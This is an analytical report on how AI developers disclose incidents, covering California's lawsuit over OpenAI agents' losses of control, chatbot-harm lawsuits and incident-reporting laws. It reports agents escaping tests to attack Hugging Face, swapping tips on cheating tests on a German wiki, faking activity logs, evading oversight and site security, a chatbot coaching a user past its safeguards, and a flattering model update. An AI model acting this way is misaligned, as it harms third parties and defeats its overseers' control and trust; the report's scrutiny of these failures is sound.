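California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. Many headlines focused on the number of incidents. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes at least 80 "undisclosed" losses of control. Scott (2026), in *OpenAI (NASDAQ: OAI) Concealed Over 80 Autonomous Agent Control Failures, California Lawsuit Alleges*, writes that OpenAI had given investigators the figure privately but never fully shared it with the public.

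The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". By the state's account, then, OpenAI disclosed the total privately. The allegation is about how often OpenAI lost control, and doesn't mean that all 80 cases were secret. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that the suit puts the number disclosed at 28, which would leave at least 52 undisclosed.

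The state also complains that OpenAI would not give it the details. By its account, it received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that OpenAI had sent to outsiders in response to its subpoenas. If that is accurate, the state had learned how many incidents there were but very little about most of them. Companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena and hand over documents in stages, so a thin first response does not prove obstruction. Still, the response resembles the practice of data-breach lawyers, who will describe an incident to regulators but not hand over a report.

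The complaint gives only the state's side and rests on "information and belief". At least one passage conflicts with OpenAI's public account. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but in OpenAI's August chronology, its own monitoring alert came first. "Lost control" may also be the state's phrase rather than OpenAI's, and the total depends heavily on what counts as a loss of control. The 80 losses of control cannot be compared directly with the 100 notices, because one incident can affect several organisations and some affect none.

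In the reply Scott quotes, OpenAI did not dispute the figure. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", and promised to keep working with the attorney general. His statement addresses the charge that OpenAI is unusually dangerous but not the charge that it withheld records.

### What employees can say

The people who spoke to Reuters took a risk, because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. Most companies have a similar rule, and OpenAI's policy also protects evidence by treating the destruction or loss of records under a legal hold as misconduct. But an employee who believes that lawyers or executives have wrongly limited an investigation has few ways to tell the public without breaking the rule against leaks or resigning. One OpenAI employee resigned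 in October and explained the decision in The Atlantic.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and released most former employees from the promise. The agreements were legal documents written by or for the company, so they are firmer evidence of legal caution than an anonymous account of what a lawyer said. But they do not explain what happened in 2026, because OpenAI had dropped the terms by then.

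The older dispute may be one reason officials now ask about employees as well as records. In August the 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. California has since accused the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents. Scott reports that Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their AI systems accessed other systems or platforms without permission.

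Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's first incident became public, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. The incidents had already happened, but Anthropic did not search for them systematically until a competitor's disclosure prompted it to. This is good evidence that public disclosure improves safety elsewhere. It also means that Anthropic could not have reported these cases promptly, because it had not yet found them.

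A count of runs helps readers see how widely the company searched. OpenAI has described its review by data volume, roughly 50 petabytes, which gives an idea of the effort but not of how many tests went wrong.

OpenAI's alert of 19 July was automated, though it came too late to stop the attack, so The Next Web goes too far in claiming that automated detection has never caught one of these breakouts at either company. The criticism is fairer for the wiki episode, because outsiders with a search tool made it public.

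Anthropic's audit and OpenAI's review suggest that companies find many of these incidents late, whatever their lawyers advise. Meta's acknowledgement shows that a third developer has the problem, but it gives little information about how quickly or fully Meta told the people affected.

### Overload, categories and commercial timing

Overload plausibly explains some of the delay. OpenAI's executives were dealing with the Hugging Face breach, and the company warned that its wider review could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). It also cannot notify sites it has not yet identified. But officials already knew about the wiki incident, and a short statement would have taken little work. Overload might also explain why managers refused to widen the investigation, though it is a less likely reason for legal advisers to refuse.

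Confusion over categories explains more than lawyers' advice does. OpenAI had treated the wiki as misalignment rather than a security incident, and researchers do not normally notify a regulator when a model cheats on a test. But OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue and had since traced it to misalignment too. If both incidents had the same kind of cause, their different labels are a poor reason for disclosing only one.

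Some of the dates are also consistent with a commercial motive. OpenAI launched its Astra model on 3 September, the day before the Reuters story, and admitted that Astra was harder to monitor and sometimes tried to evade oversight. The Next Web argues that the company disclosed a general risk but withheld a specific example of it. News of the wiki would have made that warning much more vivid to customers. But nobody has reported that the launch influenced the decision, and a company concerned only with sales would also have played down the monitoring problem.

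Legal caution is the only one of these explanations that people inside OpenAI have reportedly given, and they gave it as a reason for not extending the investigation, not for the company's silence. Their four accounts make it likely that some legal adviser opposed a wider inquiry, but don't show that lawyers kept the wiki secret, since executives could have made that decision for any of the other reasons. California's lawsuit may settle part of the question, because in discovery the state can ask OpenAI's employees when they learned about each incident and who decided not to extend the investigation. OpenAI can still claim privilege over the legal advice behind that decision.

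## How do lawsuits over harm to users change what developers admit?

When someone dies after confiding in a chatbot, the developer usually speaks to the public within days and to a court months later. The two accounts can differ sharply even when both are true. By early September 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than 60 US lawsuits over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Most concerned OpenAI's ChatGPT. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the next month, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

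### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had cut their son off from his family and become his "suicide coach". It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

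The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which did not name Adam or mention the lawsuit. OpenAI said it had planned to write later, but "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more now. It conceded that safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also admitted that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

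OpenAI answered the complaint in November and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it put the word "cause" in quotation marks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". TechSpot adds that OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, which prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. OpenAI published another blog post with the filing, in which it offered the family its "deepest sympathies" and said that the complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively.

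The August post and the November answer don't strictly contradict each other, because a safeguard can weaken in long conversations without having caused a particular death. But "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with the post, in which OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who want to hurt themselves, since a company that trains for a situation has foreseen it. OpenAI also wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time", which does not show whether it knew before April. The family's lawyers can ask about that in discovery.

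### Why the answer denies so much

A blog post is only evidence, so a company can explain it at trial. An admission in a formal answer to a lawsuit normally settles the point for the rest of the case and could be very hard to take back. California law also treats any important allegation as true if the defendant doesn't deny it. A lawyer who is unsure whether ChatGPT contributed to a death will therefore deny that it did.

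Lawyers string together "misuse" phrases for a similar reason. A defendant can lose a defence by leaving it out of the answer, so they list every version that might apply. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Conduct can meet that test even if there were other causes, so the defendant also has a reason to argue that others share the blame. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and put 40% of the fault on the user, the award would fall to $6 million.

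These rules explain the denials better than they explain the tone. OpenAI could have disputed causation without stressing that a 16-year-old had broken its terms of service. The sympathetic post OpenAI published alongside its answer suggests that the company knew the filing would sound harsh.

OpenAI has kept announcing safety changes, though these later announcements carry some risk in court too. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an update had cut undesirable responses by 65–80%, which implies that the previous version had produced roughly three to five times as many. California has its own version of Rule 407, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict product liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove carelessness. The Raines have brought such claims, so a judge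 might let the jury hear about repairs that a federal court would exclude.

OpenAI says the court has since coordinated a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding. Coordination usually lets families share what they obtain in discovery, which makes it harder for OpenAI to keep a damaging document out of the other cases by settling one.

### Character.AI's settlements

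Character.AI runs an app on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company responded the same day with condolences and a list of safety measures, as OpenAI did when it was sued ten months later. Character.AI's measures included a pop-up directing users to a crisis line and a clearer reminder that the characters were not real people.

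Character.AI moved to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. A judge considering such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Character.AI could therefore have won without disclosing what its chatbot had said to Sewell or what its staff knew. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech.

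That October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, a major change for an app popular with teenagers. The company attributed the decision to news reports and regulators' questions, and did not say that the old version had harmed anyone.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. The companies did not admit liability in their court filings. They also did not publish the terms, so outsiders do not know how much they paid or whether they promised anything besides money.

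The lost evidence probably matters more to other users than the settlement amount. At a trial, employees would have testified under oath about when they first saw minors becoming attached to the characters and which safeguards they had considered. Documents a company hands over in discovery do not automatically become public. A protective order often restricts them until someone files them with the court, and after a settlement the lawyers commonly have to return or destroy them.

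Families can have good reasons to accept these terms. A trial would have exposed their children's private messages and mental health to cross-examination, and might have ended with no compensation. But a family's settlement does not bind a state. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month and could still obtain the company's records.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for conversations about gun violence.

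About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account. Van Rootselaar opened another, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

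OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the attack. The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* that the company met provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the flagged chats. OpenAI's representatives at that meeting may not have known about the chats. The public learned of the company's internal debate from The Wall Street Journal's sources.

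OpenAI has described its rule on telling the police in several ways.

| Date | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | It "may refer" a case if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |
| December 2025 | It may disclose user data in an emergency if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury |
| February 2026 | The activity flagged in June 2025 had not met its test of a credible and imminent risk |
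| April 2026 | It notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk, which may exist even if the user never discusses a target, means or timing |

The wording in OpenAI's April post on community safety is firmer, with "we notify" replacing "may refer", and more flexible about what counts as a threat. In the passage on referrals, OpenAI describes only its current criteria, though a reader might infer that it now thinks its staff applied too strict a test in June 2025. Describing only the new rule is a common way to disclose a change without conceding that the old rule was wrong.

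Altman was more direct in a letter to the town that month, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). He admitted what OpenAI had failed to do, but did not say that the law required it to act or that a call would have prevented the shooting. A spokesperson declined to add anything.

### The apology and the lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI in April, alleging that it had stayed silent to protect its reputation and planned share offering, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). Thirty more plaintiffs followed on 2 September, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, had overruled investigators who wanted to call the police.

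Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that public relations had played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not say who made the decision. The plaintiffs pleaded the allegation partly "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but cannot yet prove. Discovery should show which side is right.

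Kwon disclosed that the investigators and the legal department both report to him. That puts OpenAI's lawyers close to decisions about calling the police, but it does not show what they advised about Van Rootselaar.

OpenAI has asked the judge to send the cases to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the police, the mental-health providers and much of the evidence on causation are there, where a California court cannot summon them. The argument is serious because the local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times and temporarily removed guns from it, so a court will have to consider what a call from OpenAI would have added.

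Moving the case to British Columbia would also change what evidence the plaintiffs can get and use. The province's rules normally let a party question one representative of a company for up to seven hours, while US federal rules allow ten depositions by default. The province's Apology Act also prevents plaintiffs from using an apology as evidence of fault, even if it admits fault. The US federal rules have no equivalent, so Altman's letter is more useful to the plaintiffs in California. Nobody has reported that either difference influenced OpenAI's motion.

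British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused the September lawsuits by leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI in California. If the mediation had succeeded, the victims might have received compensation sooner, but the public might never have seen the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT.

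### The chat logs

OpenAI's main public statements about Tumbler Ridge covered what the company had done about the account but left out what ChatGPT had said. Two articles in *Mother Jones* that autumn, at least one of them based on unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made, given advice on improving it, and explained how to get round its own safeguards by presenting scenarios as fiction. If the reports are accurate, the case against OpenAI includes what ChatGPT said as well as the company's failure to call the police.

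OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the logs sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that they had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy and that a "blanket" request was particularly inappropriate when much of the material was already known. She ordered the logs to be released on 8 December with narrow redactions, but withheld the conversations about making weapons and explosives.

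The ruling shows how lawsuits can expose what a company left out of its statements. Once the logs were part of the court record, OpenAI had to justify keeping them secret, and leaks had already weakened its case.

### Privacy as a constraint and as an excuse

OpenAI had argued for sealing the logs partly on privacy grounds. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which limits when companies can disclose users' messages. Judge Corley called the reference to provincial law "vague" and noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The RCMP had not asked for the logs to be sealed, and the province opposed sealing them. OpenAI also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT.

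Privacy was a much stronger argument in June 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to report a living user who had not committed a known crime. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they will never act on, so a developer that reports too readily could send armed officers to many harmless people and discourage others from seeking help. OpenAI said at the time of the shooting that it weighs the risk of violence against the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

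Still, even where the Stored Communications Act applies, a provider may disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's December 2025 policy on police requests contains a similar exception. The difficult question in June was whether the danger was serious enough, and privacy law left that judgment largely to the company. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, quotes the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, as saying that Parliament may have to decide what disclosure duty companies should have for such risks.

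Privacy became a weaker reason for silence after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI could reasonably have asked for a court order before giving a user's messages to a government that was preparing to sue it. Privacy laws commonly allow disclosure in response to legal demands, and even the GDPR has such an exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

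The province's privacy commissioner had less success than the court. The commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and practices and for details of ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has challenged that order in court, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). It may have a sound objection to the commissioner's powers, but user privacy would be a weak reason to withhold written policies, since they contain no user's secrets and the official requesting them is responsible for protecting privacy.

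Waldvogel and De Vynck write in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that OpenAI also declined to say how many users it had reported to the police. A total would not identify anyone, but it would let outsiders judge whether the company reports users too often or too rarely, and give plaintiffs a figure to compare with the decision on Van Rootselaar.

Users' consent can remove some of the conflict. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and that it was considering letting users nominate someone for it to contact. It began offering this option to adults in May 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

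### Two faults that developers explained within days

OpenAI was far more forthcoming about its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a first explanation the next day, then a longer one on 2 May. OpenAI wrote that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened a check on flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because other tests and early users' reactions were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

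That account gives the cause, the warning and the reason for overriding the warning. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about the June 2025 debate over Van Rootselaar.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, was also quick. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Within about two days the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions and promised to publish those instructions in future. In July, four days after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI apologised and quoted the instructions responsible. The May explanation suited xAI, since it put the blame on an employee, whom it did not name, for breaking company rules.

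Lower legal risk is a plausible reason for this candour. Nobody had yet sued OpenAI over a user's death, and neither company faced an identified victim whose lawyer could quote the explanation. But these faults were also easier to explain. Millions of people could see them, each had a recent technical cause, and the company could reverse the change within days. Nobody can trace a suicide to one line of instructions, and a full account of it would reveal a dead teenager's private conversations.

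OpenAI also made admissions when its legal exposure was high. On the day the Raines sued, it conceded the weakness in long conversations. Earlier that month, it had written that GPT-4o "fell short" in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI described general weaknesses and future repairs but did not say who had made which decisions. Legal exposure seems to affect how specific a developer is more than whether it speaks at all.

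OpenAI's quick explanations in April and May 2025 covered only one faulty update. Before OpenAI released that update, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

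## Which AI incidents must be reported, and who gets to read the reports?

Most of the incidents that OpenAI's agents caused in 2026 either fell outside the AI reporting laws then in force or were borderline enough for a lawyer to argue that they did. Even when a law applies, the report goes to officials, who generally keep it confidential.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
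|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | August 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of such models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Reportable incident | Death or injury from tampering or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Close to California's definition | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | The same harms, without the separate cybersecurity category |
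| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Concluding, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Learning that the model was involved | Learning of the incident and its likely link to the AI system |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
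| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office | National authorities, or in some cases the AI Office |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records requests | Goes to the state, not the public | Officials must protect confidential information | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

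### California's threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
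- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. A California State Assembly analysis describes how legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, for instance by dropping a requirement for independent audits. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

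At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt, so the first three categories did not apply. It is less clear whether the fourth did. The outside reviewers' report, published 16 days after the hearing, described agents faking parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. A lawyer for the state could argue that a model that hides its activity while attacking another company makes a catastrophic cyberattack more likely. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which falls far short of causing $1 billion in damage.

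An incident report under SB 53 can be short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. But explaining why an incident qualifies comes close to an admission. The rules for reporting dangerous consumer products expressly allow a company to deny fault, while SB 53 has no such provision. This gives lawyers a reason to conclude that a borderline incident does not qualify.

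California may also learn of some lesser incidents from confidential summaries that large developers must send the state. These summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their models, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

The state can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other agencies. The public will get only an annual summary, starting in 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. The secrecy rule applies to the state's copy, but nothing in SB 53 prevents a plaintiff from requesting the company's own copy in discovery.

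The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that publishes an account of an incident below the reporting threshold can therefore take on a legal risk that it would have avoided by staying silent.

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, but it defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The legislative session ended ten days later. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the AI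 laws signed on 30 September, describes no change to incident reporting.

SB 53 requires a yearly review of whether its definitions of the models and developers it covers are out of date, with the first due by January 2027. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York's lost definition

The RAISE Act originally defined reportable incidents much more broadly. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The San Francisco Public Press contrasted it with California's bill because New York's required reports even when serious harm was only possible.

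Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law is closer to SB 53 but has a shorter deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. California's threshold may therefore become the usual one in the US, although California officials said it did not cover the summer's best-known AI incident.

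### The two EU duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The specific deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

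The code gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The initial deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July.

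Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. As under the GDPR, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

Article 73 took effect in August 2026, but later amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). The article will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

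Latham & Watkins, another law firm, warns that companies that fail to report could also face civil claims from users. For a large developer, the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover is far more than California's $1 million, so a lawyer has more reason to recommend reporting a borderline incident in the EU than in California.

### The German wiki under each law

OpenAI's agents left roughly 18,000 messages on DseWiki. The incident is a good test of these definitions because it was a clear loss of control that injured nobody.

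Only the fourth category of incident in SB 53 could apply. The agents used the wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests, which a regulator could describe as deceiving the developer. But the category also requires that the agents were subverting OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes the agents deceiving the site's security systems, but the category covers only deception of the developer. Counsel advising against a report would have had the better argument, and Mission Local also concluded that the law did not cover the wiki.

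**The RAISE Act** was not yet in force, and the amended version would probably give the same answer as California's law. The question would have been much harder to decide under the original bill. The agents were plainly doing something nobody had requested, so the dispute would have been about the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the posts were spam on an almost abandoned website. The state could have replied that agents are harder to control when they coordinate and restore deleted messages.

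**Article 55 and the code.** The Next Web found that the wiki incident did not fit neatly into the code's categories. A moderator can delete unwanted text, so it is hard to call the damage serious harm to property. The case for a cybersecurity breach is stronger, since Lukasz Olejnik considered the agents' tampering attempted hacking. But OpenAI disputes that, and the breach would also have to be serious to qualify.

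If it was a serious breach, a five-day reporting deadline applied. The Nightingale researchers think OpenAI staff shut the agents down around 22 June, which would put the deadline at about 27 June. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an engineer can stop a misbehaving test without recognising a serious incident. But Reuters' sources say officials knew about the wiki weeks before the 4 September story, so even on their account the deadline would probably have passed before publication.

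The reporting duty in Article 73 did not apply because the agents were doing web research in tests, which is not one of the law's high-risk uses.

OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would probably also have excluded the wiki, because anyone can read its pages and the agents are not known to have taken anything confidential. OpenAI published the proposal two weeks before the Reuters story, when some of its officials may already have known about the wiki. Nobody has reported that the wiki influenced the proposal's wording.

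### What did OpenAI tell the European Commission?

On 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, according to The Brussels Times. OpenAI had not publicly disclosed the wiki before Reuters revealed it on 4 September. If the company had already reported the wiki to the Commission by then, it had informed a regulator in confidence while withholding the information from the public.

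The date of the report is therefore crucial, but the Commission would not give it. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), an EFE news agency story, does not say whether the report came before or after the press coverage. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident, which contradicts what Regnier appeared to mean. OpenAI may have filed only after the story broke, which Euractiv might not count. Or Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face, which both accounts say OpenAI filed.

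A lawyer would have good reason to advise a company to tell only the regulator. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and failing to file one can lead to a large fine. A public statement has no such protection. OpenAI's dealings with California fit this pattern. The state alleges that the company privately admitted more than 80 losses of control, well above the number it had made public.

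But OpenAI did not formally report every incident to the EU either. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it knew of the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incidents" narrowly.

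The evidence therefore better supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI tells officials about incidents that the law clearly covers or that investigators ask about. Officials may learn no more than the public does about other incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research group GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

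Keeping a report confidential can protect a victim whose systems are still vulnerable. But other developers may not learn from the failure, because the EU does not require companies to share the lessons routinely. GovAI recommends extending the duty to report to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would probably have covered the wiki incident without anyone having to decide whether it was a hack.

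### Does the AI Act cover models in testing?

The Commission's public position hardened during September. On the 11th, Regnier said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office had judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient.

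On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, so counsel has a stronger reason to answer fully than when the company volunteers documents. The answers would still normally be confidential.

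The companies may have a more basic defence, that the law does not cover these incidents at all. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree on this point, and some argue that an exemption for research excludes such testing. The law's wording gives their argument some support. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out prototypes used for research before their release. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI said it never intended to release.

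The Commission can point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents attacked a real company. OpenAI could respond that it meant the test to stay inside a closed environment, and that an escape does not make it a real-world test.

The Commission's stronger argument comes from its 2025 guidelines, under which a model's life begins with its main training run and includes any later versions the provider makes, before or after release. If the prototype came from the same run as a product already on sale, the Commission could treat both as one model. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and the argument would fail for an entirely new model that had not yet reached the market.

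Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. A broad exemption for unreleased models would leave a serious gap, because developers test their most capable models before releasing them. If companies accept the Commission's jurisdiction to avoid a legal dispute, the size of that gap may remain unknown.

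### The federal process

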